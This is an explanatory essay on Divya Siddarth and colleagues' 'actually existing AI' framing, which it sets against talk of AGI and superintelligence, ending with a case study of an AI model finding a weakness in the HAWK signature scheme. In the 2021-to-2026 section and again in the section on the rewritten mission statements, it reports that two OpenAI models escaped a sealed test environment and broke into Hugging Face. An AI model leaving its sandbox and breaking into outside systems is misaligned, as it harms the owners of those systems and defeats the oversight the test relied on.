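# "Actually existing AI": Divya Siddarth's framing and the case for discussing AI by its present limits instead of superintelligence

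## The phrase, its authors and the ideas it was set against

The phrase "actually existing AI" comes from *How AI Fails Us*, a Harvard University discussion paper by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, dated December 1, 2021. It refers to artificial intelligence "as currently funded, constructed, and concentrated in the economy", together with the ambition that guides the funding, which is to build machines that work without people and outdo them at nearly everything. The seven authors thought this ambition wasteful and dangerous. They wanted researchers and funders to turn to technology that helps people work with one another.

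The phrase also suggests that people who discuss AI in public should stick to existing systems rather than hypothetical superhuman machines, a simpler idea that the paper does not state. Different evidence bears on each idea, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Siddarth and her co-authors

Divya Siddarth co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on how ordinary people can have a say in making powerful technologies. She graduated from Stanford in 2018 and later worked as a political economist and "social technologist" in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer. The paper's title page lists her affiliations as Microsoft and the RadicalXChange Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes new designs for markets and voting. Eight days after the paper's date, she published an essay on the same theme in the magazine Noema, arguing that wanting to transcend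 what makes people human does not serve humanity.

Her later work brought her closer to the companies she had criticised. In 2023 she and Saffron Huang, the nonprofit's other founder, persuaded the AI company Anthropic to join an exercise in which 1,000 members of the public drew up values for an AI assistant. Anthropic's researchers then tested those values on its chatbot, Claude. According to TIME, they found it slightly less biased and no worse at its tasks, and the company added one of the public's principles, on answers that suit people with disabilities, to the rules for the live product. That September, the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that both founders would join it on secondment to develop "social evaluations" of the most advanced models. The taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), where Siddarth was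 AI and Democracy lead, according to her own organisation. She has been a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute since October 2024, according to her profile there.

Siddarth co-wrote the critique while working for the company that was funding OpenAI, and later joined a government team whose concerns included future models that might worsen cyberattacks or biological threats. This suggests that she considers future AI a legitimate subject.

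Siddarth is listed first on the paper, followed by the other six in alphabetical order. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Danielle Allen is a political theorist at Harvard. Kate Crawford, of the University of Southern California and Microsoft Research, studies the labour, raw materials and politics behind AI. James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, is the only one of the seven whose main field is machine learning. E. Glen Weyl is an economist who, like Siddarth, listed RadicalXChange and Microsoft as affiliations. Three of the seven therefore have ties to Microsoft, whose investment in OpenAI the paper criticises. The paper discloses the connection.

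Parts of the argument were older than the paper. In spring 2021 the magazine Boston Review ran a forum in *Redesigning AI* around a lead essay by Acemoglu, with Crawford among the respondents. Acemoglu argued, in MIT Sloan's summary, that AI research automates too much work and invests too little in making workers productive, but that governments, changed norms and democratic oversight could still alter its course. He has since become a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, an annual survey of AI's capabilities and risks, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The seven co-authors say they "disagree on many things", so "Siddarth's framing" is shorthand for a joint position, and any single sentence of it may not reflect her personal view.

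### A phrase borrowed from socialism

"Actually existing socialism" was a catchphrase of the Soviet Union and its allies in the Brezhnev years, from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s. Ruling parties used it to defend themselves, arguing that other kinds of socialism existed only in the minds of their advocates, while theirs had factories and ministries. But the phrase also implied a gap between the doctrine and people's lives under it, and critics adopted it for that reason. The East German dissident Rudolf Bahro, in *The Alternative in Eastern Europe* (1977), used it to describe states that had kept wage labour and social inequality, added censorship, and put everything under officials who answered only to their superiors.

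In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Siddarth and colleagues say they took their terminology from the "standard distinction" between actually existing socialism, or actually existing capitalism, and the theoretical ideal of either. They wanted to discuss the AI that three organisations were building: OpenAI, with funding from Microsoft; DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company; and Facebook's AI laboratory. They therefore set aside definitions that had little influence on those organisations, and speculation about future machines without regard to who was paying for them.

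The parallel is loose in one respect. Bahro still believed in socialism and faulted the states of Eastern Europe for falling short of it, whereas Siddarth and her co-authors also reject the very goal of building autonomous machines that surpass humans. They think a company that fully achieved this goal would have made matters worse.

### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

That ideal goes by several names, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) complains, fairly, that writers often swap them without noticing.

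Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical system that matches people across most intellectual work. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it in the following decade. Definitions still vary. OpenAI's mission statement, which Siddarth and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines it as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can. A machine might meet one definition and not the other, because much paid work is physical and many intellectual tasks are unpaid.

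Another difficulty is that AI abilities develop unevenly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Because progress is so uneven, there is no clear point at which AGI arrives, and the paper recommends watching for particular dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research unaided. Siddarth and colleagues had also found AGI "poorly defined", a rare point of agreement between people who take superintelligence very seriously and people who would rather discuss something else. *Superintelligence Strategy* still uses the more distant threshold of superintelligence, because "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks" is at least a clear description. The 2021 paper examines the companies instead of defining a threshold.

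AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which performs a single function, but the term "narrow" no longer fits systems such as ChatGPT. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow, alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Yet ChatGPT performs more than one function. The same passage reports that it does well in reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, and poorly in long-term memory storage and speed.

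The idea of superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to invent anything again.

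The philosopher Nick Bostrom later replaced Good's word with "superintelligence". His 1998 definition, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adopts, describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a close variant, and *AI as IA* (2025) notes that this variant does not specify how anyone would build such an intellect or whether it would be conscious. Bostrom also allowed for superintelligence within a single domain. By that looser standard, an example may have existed when Siddarth and colleagues wrote. They say that computers already beat people at predicting the structure of proteins. They also praise DeepMind's AlphaFold, which does this, as a model of useful AI, so they evidently do not object to superhuman skill as such.

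The singularity is a supposed point after which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict human affairs. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word this sense in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* links AGI, superintelligence and the singularity in a chain: AGI might improve itself repeatedly, superintelligence could emerge from that, and change could then become so rapid that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Each step is a separate conjecture that the definitions don't settle, so one can think AGI likely and runaway self-improvement unlikely.

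Siddarth and colleagues name Bostrom and Kurzweil as thinkers whose work feeds the outlook they oppose. They describe an AI community "largely trapped" in the belief that superintelligence is coming and that the only task left is to control it, and they compare this to religious groups that arrange their lives around the end of the world. They want "an ecology rather than an eschatology" (the study of last things). They also quote verses by Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister and now a research fellow at Siddarth's nonprofit. One line, "the Plurality is here", answers the title of Kurzweil's book. Still, they had some contact with people who work on the long-term risks of AI, and their acknowledgements thank two of them, Andrew Critch and Allan Dafoe.

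### AI in 2021 and in 2026

When the paper came out, the AI of the day was GPT-3, AlphaFold and Copilot. GPT-3 was a language model from 2020 that continued whatever text a user gave it. DeepMind had released AlphaFold's code and first public database in July 2021, and Copilot, which suggested code to programmers, had been in preview since June 2021. ChatGPT was a year away. In September 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* expected AGI within the century but judged systems like GPT-3 too limited in understanding and generality to be a significant threat to humanity. By late 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems, found AI matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of fields, and called it plausible that the trend would lead to AGI in the coming years. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed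 that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) replied that he was wrong.

Altman may well be wrong, but his remark shows how much the use of these terms has changed. In 2021 "singularity" meant something far off, and a writer who wanted to stay with the present could leave it out. Now the head of a leading AI company applies it to the present. The meaning of "present-day AI" has changed too. In 2021 it meant a text-completer and a coding aid, and by the summer of 2026 it included software that could break into another company's computers without anyone telling it to leave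 the test.

### The paper's concept and the present-capabilities rule

Many other writers have also been suspicious of talk about superintelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan attacked technology leaders' story that godlike machines are inevitable and that only their makers can keep humanity safe from them. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Newport responded to several Anthropic employees who had said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligence.

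Taken one step further, such suspicion becomes a rule that public discussion of AI should keep to what systems can do and are doing now. This present-capabilities rule is about what people should discuss, and it depends on a judgement that superhuman AI is too remote or too doubtful to deserve the attention. A surprising new model can therefore weaken the case for the rule, or at least change what people can say under it.

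The paper uses "actually existing AI" to describe an enterprise, including who pays for AI, who controls it and what they hope to build. Siddarth and colleagues find that this enterprise is committed to competition with humans, autonomy and centralization. More capable machines do not refute that description. If anything, they make it more important, since control over a stronger technology is worth more. The hopes are as much a part of the description as the money. Siddarth and colleagues write that speculation about the future steers today's investment, and that they are criticising "actually envisioned" AI as well as the existing kind. A strict rule of discussing only present capabilities, applied in December 2021, would have limited discussion to what GPT-3 and its contemporaries could do, and excluded the companies' mission statements, where the paper's own definition begins.

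## What the 2021 paper means by the phrase

Siddarth and colleagues call actually existing AI a "vision", and in the same sentence define it as AI "as currently funded, constructed, and concentrated in the economy". Taken alone, the definition describes an industry, and a researcher who followed it would study who pays for AI, who builds it and who ends up controlling it. In the next paragraph, they call their main target a vision too. That target is autonomous machine intelligence that would match and then surpass people, both at particular tasks and in the generality of their thinking.

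"How AI Fails Us" puts an industry and a vision under one name because companies choose their staff, computers and projects partly by what they hope to build. An account of the spending that left out this hope would be incomplete, so the paper criticizes "actually envisioned" AI along with the existing kind. The definition excludes speculation about superintelligence, such as a philosopher's puzzle, unless a laboratory raises money or chooses projects based on it.

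"How AI Fails Us" does not use the term consistently, though. The authors apply it to a vision, a research programme, a community and a class of "AEAI systems", and the systems are the hardest to reconcile with the definition. They include Facebook's practice of ranking posts by the attention they attract, which the authors say helped fuel genocide in Myanmar, though nobody built a news feed to reach general intelligence. The authors also trace the robotics behind factory automation to "the previous generation of AEAI in the 1980s", even though the definition includes the word "currently". They defend this broad use by arguing that the programme teaches people to turn complicated social questions into quantities to maximise. They anticipate the reply that capitalism is the real culprit, and point out that clicks are a poor measure even of long-run profit. That shows that the companies measured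 badly, but not that they learned to do so from people who wanted to build general intelligence. The definition fits the three laboratories that the authors name much better than it fits everything they blame on AEAI.

### Three commitments from three slogans

Siddarth and colleagues start from the stated goals of the most powerful laboratories to avoid attacking a straw man. They quote OpenAI's mission statement, which refers to "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans. They also quote Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, on the aim to "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else", and give "Human-level AI" as the goal of Yann LeCun, the founder of Facebook AI Research (FAIR). They find three shared commitments in these statements.

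Human competition is the aim of building a general intelligence that is defined by human abilities and will surpass them. OpenAI and LeCun openly compare machines with people. Hassabis speaks of "solving" intelligence without mentioning people, so *How AI Fails Us* has to infer the comparison. It argues that to speak of "solving" intelligence is to treat it as one well-defined thing, and that since people are the usual example of intelligence, a machine that solved it would at least have to outperform them. The paper concedes that DeepMind's actual work has often avoided a single-minded comparison with humans.

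They use "autonomy" to mean that the machine works without human input or oversight, and that its builders count this independence as success. OpenAI's statement contains the word. The authors picture the intelligence in Hassabis's slogan solving everything else "itself", but "itself" is their addition. Hassabis says "use that", which implies a human user, so the slogan would suit a scientific instrument in human hands, which is roughly what AlphaFold became. LeCun's phrase doesn't mention autonomy. The authors come close to admitting this when they call the commitment "least visible" there, and they point instead to his frequent talk of "autonomous AI" elsewhere.

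Centralization, the gathering of capital and decisions under a small group of engineers, does not appear in any of the slogans. *How AI Fails Us* presents it as a practical consequence of the other two commitments, although it also finds a centralized future in a 2021 essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman. A laboratory that wants credit for a machine that is intelligent on its own has a reason to spend more and involve fewer people, because more resources "inside the box" strengthen its claim and help from outsiders weakens it.

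Their example is GPT-3. By their account, Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in a single year to develop it, with a staff of about 150, or a little under $7 million per person. They say the ratio of Soviet investment in 1975 to employees of Gosplan, the state planning agency, was roughly the same, but they give no Soviet figures. They base their broader claim, that this must be one of the largest investments so small a group has ever directed, on "our collective knowledge of economic history".

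Later in the paper, the authors return to the Soviet comparison and rewrite two of the mission statements to show what they think the statements mean. OpenAI's becomes a promise that "universal central planning" will benefit all of humanity, and they explain this as "a centralized command economy run by a technocratic elite". DeepMind's becomes "Solve central planning", with an instruction to trust the planners to solve everything else. They don't rewrite LeCun's goal, perhaps because he doesn't mention what anyone would do with the machine.

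The rewritten sentence is satire, but it also makes an argument. It replaces OpenAI's description of autonomous systems doing the work with one of an elite running those systems. The change is fair only if machine autonomy is a fiction and people always direct the machines, as the authors believe. Someone who thinks machines could escape their makers' control would reject it, because an elite that cannot control its systems poses a different danger from one that can. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are an awkward case for the rewrite, since nobody had told them to leave their test environment.

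### How much the slogans can bear

Three slogans are weak evidence about a whole field, and a hostile reader could easily have picked others. OpenAI promises, in the same charter as its mission statement, to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Siddarth and colleagues omit this promise, although it is the one line that directly concerns centralization. They also omit a line that supports their argument, in which the company expects to need "substantial resources".

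FAIR's official mission differed from LeCun's phrase. In 2020 Facebook AI described it as advancing the state of the art "through open research for the benefit of all", and a laboratory that publishes its research openly is not an obvious example of centralization. Still, other sources document the ambition the 2021 paper describes. Fortune (2020) reported that LeCun set the lab up "with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence", and Meta's *AI Research* page also gives "human-level intelligence" as the aim. In 2018 Facebook described the goal more modestly, as understanding intelligence "so that we might create intelligent machines".

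The slogan leaves out LeCun's sense that human-level AI may be far off. He is an ambitious researcher, but hardly one preoccupied with the end of the world. In The Next Web (2020), he said that researchers did not know how many "brick walls" they would have to get through to reach rat-level intelligence, then cat-level, then human-level. He thought the first might take one year or twenty.

OpenAI's slogans have also changed. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described new principles from Altman that focused less on a future AGI and more on power. In another statement, OpenAI says it does not want to see power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals", while keeping AGI in its mission. Siddarth and her co-authors would presumably answer that such words matter little until control over the money and the computers changes as well. That seems right,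 but by the same reasoning, OpenAI's 2018 wording can't show that it centralizes power.

The three commitments therefore don't have equal support. The laboratories' mission statements establish human competition fairly well, though more clearly for OpenAI and Facebook than for DeepMind. They establish autonomy only for OpenAI, so the other two laboratories require other evidence. Centralization has to be shown from evidence about capital and control. *How AI Fails Us* is worded cautiously enough to allow this, since it says that the commitments "are well reflected in" the mission statements, which is weaker than saying that the statements prove them.

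The commitments do not describe everything the laboratories make. Siddarth and colleagues count OpenAI's work on Copilot as a departure from "the GPT-3 paradigm" because it builds on what human programmers can do. Near the end, they say they do not mean to accuse most AI researchers of violating most of their principles most of the time. They object to the direction in which the most powerful institutions are pulling the field.

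### Why the target is not AGI

*How AI Fails Us* gives two reasons for criticizing "actually existing AI" rather than AGI, even though the companies speak of general intelligence. The first is that AGI is an end state, while the paper aims to describe a practice. The paper grants that many people in the industry aspire to AGI, but argues that this aspiration does not capture the "material inputs and practical goals" of their work. Someone could have a perfect definition of AGI and still not know who labelled the data, where the electricity came from or what the investors expected in return.

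The second reason is that "many of us", evidently not all seven authors, think AGI is too poorly defined to oppose meaningfully. Campaigning against AGI would imply that it is a coherent goal, and might make it look more worth pursuing.

"How AI Fails Us" treats the idea of intelligence as one general quality, detached from other people and from any particular task, as confused. Yet its definition of "actually existing AI" ends with "a centralizing aspiration towards human-surpassing, autonomous intelligence", and most readers would take the second half of that as a description of AGI. The two positions are compatible, because people may spend real money pursuing a badly defined goal, and an economist can study the spending without understanding the goal. The paper also grants that competing with humans on benchmarks is "at least a meaningful objective", if a bad one.

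Other critics have since taken the opposite approach and attacked the term "AGI" directly. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference, that the term creates an "illusion of consensus", because people use it as though they agreed on a goal when they do not. The paper lists eight things researchers have meant by "generality" alone, including the variety of tasks a system performs, whether people could train it for any task, and how well it does on data it wasn't trained on. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues decline to offer their own definition of AGI.

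They also use the term "goal lottery" for when a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives, without enough scientific, engineering or social merit. OpenAI's definition is one of their examples, because it reduces a complicated set of questions to economic value. They recommend several specific goals instead of one grand one. If the field must have a single aim, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is close to the view of Siddarth and her co-authors.

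But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also note that some researchers who favour AGI as a goal, such as Morris and colleagues in 2023, examine the disagreements about what it means. So a careful writer can discuss AGI without implying that everyone means the same thing by it. The 2021 paper also offers no evidence that opposing the goal strengthens it, and OpenAI had already put the term in its charter three years earlier. The first reason is much better, because someone could accept a definition of AGI and still need another term for the companies, money and labour involved in trying to build it.

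"How AI Fails Us" rejects two other definitions of AI. The first is a list of tools, such as deep neural networks or statistical decision aids. The paper calls this too narrow because these were not the standard techniques for most of AI's history, and people in statistics and other fields used them for years with little interest in building a mind. Such a list also omits the labour and natural resources that make AI work. The second definition covers every digital technology, which the paper dismisses as a marketing habit. Bender (2026) complains that people still apply "artificial intelligence" to "diverse and unrelated technologies" without defining it precisely. She notes that the founding proposal of the 1950s already grouped programming languages and neural networks with machines that improve themselves.

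Defining AI by its builders' purpose avoids both problems, but it means nobody can tell whether a model belongs to actually existing AI by inspecting it. Two companies could train identical models, one to replace its clerks and the other to help them, and only the first model would clearly belong. The definition is acceptable for a critique of where investment goes, but it would be hard to write into a law.

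### What the paper says about the future

These definitions don't rule out discussing machines that do not exist yet, but the paper gives some support to the present-capabilities rule. Siddarth and colleagues describe the dangers of handing social decisions to opaque algorithms as "very much a present, rather than a future, concern". In their section on evidence, they concentrate on harms that social scientists have already documented. They also refer skeptically to the "(supposedly inevitable)" challenges of superintelligence.

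Although "How AI Fails Us" emphasizes evidence from the present, its argument also concerns the future. It argues that present harms will worsen if the industry continues on its course, "resulting in dangerous long-term futures". It uses Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", an imagined machine that pursues one trivial goal at everybody's expense, as a reason not to build powerful autonomous systems. It also finds a similar worry in its own tradition. According to the paper, Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows in 1968, started a rival research project in 1962 partly out of concern about early AI's "potentially existential harm to humanity".

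"How AI Fails Us" says that many of the technologies that came out of actually existing AI, including the networks behind today's language models, have "genuine utility if applied for human empowerment". It locates the danger in the effort to use these techniques to exceed human capabilities "as rapidly as possible", rather than in what a given technique can do. A list of a system's present capabilities would therefore not be enough to judge it by the paper's standard. A crude program that secretly scores loan applicants could be worse, by that standard, than a superhuman one that predicts protein shapes.

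"How AI Fails Us" groups AI safety researchers with people who work on ethics and regulation, as partial allies who try to limit the damage that autonomous systems might do. A footnote credits the safety community with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should remain uncertain about their goals and keep checking with people. The paper partly shares these groups' worry but disagrees about the remedy, objecting that most of this work accepts such systems as likely or inevitable. It compares the work to diversifying the aristocracy of Old Regime France and warns that it may lend respectability to the whole enterprise.

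### Siddarth's later words

Siddarth used the phrase again a year after the paper, in *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, a talk at a conference on reimagining democracy. She applied it to "current approaches to AI" and repeated, nearly word for word, that these approaches misunderstand intelligence, which is "not autonomous, but social and relational". In the same talk she called AI powerful already and thought it could become far more powerful. She evidently saw no conflict between this forecast and her critique.

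She also discussed how to align a superintelligence with human values before anyone builds one. Safety researchers find this hard because nobody can say what human values are. Siddarth agreed that it was hard, but argued that people have never needed one formula for everything they value because they have institutions for settling disagreements about values, including elections, contracts, legal codes and even markets. This is a good answer to the claim that society must first agree on its values, though it does less to solve the engineering problem of getting a machine to follow whatever the institutions decide.

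The founding paper of her nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, used another term, "transformative" technologies, for those with a high likelihood of significantly altering society, such as birth control, air travel and the internet. An AI could meet that standard without being superhuman. Yet the Project warned that leaving transformative AI to profit-seeking markets "could lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also cited the failures of central planning, this time to argue against entrusting advanced technology to a few companies or states for safety's sake.

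On December 1, 2025, four years after the Harvard paper, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI posted another of Siddarth's talks, *AI + Democracy*. In it, Siddarth (2025) spoke of "multiple paths to people losing power and agency due to transformative AI" and did not use the phrase "actually existing AI". She described two paths. AI might corrupt the institutions through which people now have a say, for instance by rigging elections or making markets less fair. Or elections and markets might continue as before while the important decisions were made elsewhere, so that having a voice in elections and markets no longer mattered. She was working mainly on the first because she expected it to lead to the second. Both concern how AI may affect society in the future, so a strict rule of discussing only present capabilities would have excluded most of this discussion.

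Siddarth still holds much of the 2021 argument. She thinks central planning fails because no centre can gather all the information it needs, and she suggests that limiting concentrated power may be democracy's most important job. In All Tech Is Human's *Divya Siddarth profile interview*, she hopes for a move "from artificial general intelligence to augmented collective intelligence", with AI that amplifies human agency. But she now allows that concentrated power can be efficient and "give us a bunch of great things" if people constrain it early enough. The 2021 paper also treated autonomy as a mistake, whereas she now wants people to have personal AI agents that help them choose and negotiate, if the agents are faithful to their owners' preferences and easy to audit.

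Siddarth's relationship with the industry has changed more than her theory. The paper she co-wrote in 2021 recast OpenAI's mission as a command economy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025), the nonprofit's review of its year, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft Research as partners and Google's charitable arm as a funder. It describes work to include public opinion in how laboratories test their most advanced models. In her 2025 talk, Siddarth said public input had been useful for learning what people want but "not that helpful for constraints on power", because the people consulted often had no leverage and the exercises had been voluntary.

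## What the framing asks of researchers and commentators

Much of the practical advice in Siddarth and colleagues' paper amounts to checking whether people are doing part of the work before calling a system autonomous. The paper opens with a line from Edgar Allan Poe about a chess-playing machine that toured Europe and America. Poe complained that clever people kept calling it "a pure machine, unconnected with human agency in its movements", but a chess player was hiding inside.

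The authors don't set out a checklist, but their definition and their complaints imply one. Someone describing an AI system in their spirit would have to answer these questions:

- Who paid for it?
- Who owns it?
- What labour, data and energy went into it?
- What did people do to produce the result that its makers call autonomous?
- Whom does it replace, and whom does it help?
- Who decides on its use?

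The question about autonomy concerns people at both ends of the pay scale. Siddarth and colleagues argue that the "myth" of autonomy hides some kinds of human labour altogether, and that it also hides the small technical elite whose "scaffolding" determines how a system works and for whom.

### What the authors want people to measure

AI developers usually measure progress by comparing a system with a person on the same task. Siddarth and colleagues think this "human parity" is a poor target, partly for an economic reason given in a footnote. They argue that a machine much worse or much better than people at a task is not a significant substitute for them, so improving it does workers little harm. Near human level, employers start replacing people with machines, often for a small gain in output. Aiming at parity therefore concentrates the field's work in the range where it is least useful.

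The argument is plausible for weak machines but doubtful for strong ones. Another of the paper's footnotes contains a counterexample, calculating machines, which replaced the low-paid human "computers" of the nineteenth century. The claim makes more sense if limited to further improvements to a machine that has already taken over a task.

Siddarth and her co-authors would rather measure complementarity, meaning how much more people can do with a system than without it. Video conferencing scores well by that standard even though it imitates no human ability.

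They also want researchers to evaluate what a technology did to jobs after it has spread. Where it did harm, they want redistribution and better jobs than the ones it automated. People who supply data or labour should get credit, decent conditions and pay. If the data come from a particular community, that community should have a collective say in the design and use of the model and a share of any profit. This is easier to imagine when the data come from a hospital's patients than when they come from much of the web, where nearly everyone has contributed a little.

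Their last and most ambitious request is that companies measure and report how a technology changes the distribution of economic and political power, alongside the environmental and social figures that many already publish. The authors list some things to measure, such as the concentration of wealth, resources and decision-making, but propose no unit or formula.

### Digital plurality and vTaiwan

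Siddarth and colleagues call their alternative "digital plurality". They decline to name one correct path for technology because doing so would repeat the mistake of centralization. Instead, they offer three principles to replace competition, autonomy and centralization. Complementarity means technology should work with existing human abilities and institutions instead of replacing them. Participation means people help choose goals as well as reach them. Mutualism means many separate projects build on one another without a central plan.

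None of this excludes machine learning. One of the paper's examples is eBird, where birdwatchers from almost every country have uploaded more than a billion records with help from an app that uses deep learning to identify birds.

The paper's most ambitious example is vTaiwan, which grew out of the Sunflower Movement, a student-led protest that demanded a more open government in Taiwan. A collective of civic hackers called g0v built software for setting agendas and finding consensus, and the activists later became "reverse mentors" to cabinet ministers. Much of vTaiwan's discussion ran on Pol.is, a program that lets people vote on one another's short statements and picks out those that win support from groups who otherwise disagree.

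This example shows all three principles. People deliberate while the software sorts what they say, they help decide what the discussion is about, and anyone can reuse the open-source code. Siddarth and colleagues describe a later project in which thousands of residents and businesses pooled readings from their own sensors, producing a better live picture of Taiwan's environment than the centralized sensors did.

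They report that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people have taken part in vTaiwan and a second platform, Join. That figure combines the two platforms and doesn't show how often the government did what participants wanted. They ask everybody else to measure their effects, but concede that they "cannot provide any empirical measure" of the collective impact of such projects, because existing research programmes don't try to measure the kinds of value involved.

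### The questions applied to HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or website comes from its claimed source. Its designers built it to resist quantum computers, and by May 2026 it had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK. The work took one researcher and about 60 hours, and cost roughly $100,000.

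A HAWK public key is a disguised description of a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key undoes the disguise. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025), two cryptographers in Amsterdam, showed that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could cut the problem to half its size or less, but they did not have a symmetry that worked.

Mythos found a way to compute a symmetry. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, describes the method, which uses only the public key to build a second lattice of half the rank. One of the shortest vectors in this lattice reveals the symmetry, and finding that vector takes most of the computation. Van Gent and Pulles's procedure then recovers a key that signs as well as the original.

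For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that a full recovery takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, Straznickas and Weis prove that the work falls from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸, and estimate less rigorously that it falls to about 2⁸¹. The 2⁸¹ estimate is closer to the company's statement that the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half. Either way, the larger versions remain impractical to attack.

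Anthropic paid for the 60 hours. The $100,000 is the price of using the model, so it leaves out the researchers' salaries and the cost of training Mythos. Other employers had paid for the earlier research, including the Dutch national institute where van Gent and Pulles worked.

*Who owns it?* Anthropic owns Mythos Preview and chose not to release it generally, giving access only to a small set of partners in a defensive security programme. The company published the attack, with code that works on HAWK-256. Outsiders could therefore check the result but not rerun the search that produced it.

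*What labour, data and energy went in?* The available sources answer this only in part. Anthropic's announcement gives hours and dollars but no energy figure. *Anthropic*, a third-party summary of the model's safety documentation, lists web-crawler data and crowd workers who compared answers, evaluated safety and tried to make the model misbehave, but it gives no headcount or wages. For this task, the most valuable data may have been the published cryptography papers that Mythos reviewed before it started.

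*What did people do?* The researcher who ran the project knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic says the advice was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Two AI agents found the key idea between them. One dismissed it too early as infeasible, and the other made it work. Straznickas and Weis describe the human contribution as mainly "directing, organizing and verifying AI work".

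The attack also relies on other people's work, including an algorithm by Léo Ducas, who, like Pulles, helped design HAWK. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step was missing, and Ducas says that the last step is often easier "because you know where you want to go". A human reached similar results later the same week, though it is unclear how independently. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for helping them credit earlier work properly, "something AI-assisted work makes more difficult". That difficulty matters to anyone who wants contributors to get credit and pay.

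Van Gent and Ducas were judging with hindsight, and both had a stake in the matter. Before the attack, NIST had reported that earlier techniques of this kind did not appear to apply to HAWK. People had built nearly everything the attack needed, but nobody had put it together, so the model made a real contribution, even if "60 hours" greatly understates the work behind the attack.

*Whom does the model replace or help?* It helps anyone who would have relied on HAWK, and it let a non-specialist direct research that had needed specialists. Anthropic calls the model's cryptography research "at the level of top experts", which is the kind of parity claim the 2021 paper objects to. A test of complementarity would compare what cryptographers find with and without the model, and the announcement contains no such comparison.

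It does show that people's time now goes into checking results. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK result was easier to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether the recovered key signs a message. A cryptographer writing on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) also considers checking the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones.

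*Who decides on its use?* Anthropic chose the target and controlled who learned of the weakness first, but HAWK's designers decided how to respond, openly and within a public competition. Anthropic told them in June, gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners, and published on July 28. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Doubling the key size would have restored its security but made it less efficient, and efficiency was the main reason to prefer HAWK. NIST now lists it as withdrawn.

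### The question about the next model

The framing's questions all concern systems that somebody has already built, so a commentator could answer them all correctly and still not know how long a signature key should be. Designers have to pick key sizes that will withstand attacks nobody has invented yet, for as long as people use the scheme. To do that, they need to know what attacks the next model will find, which the framing doesn't prompt anyone to ask.

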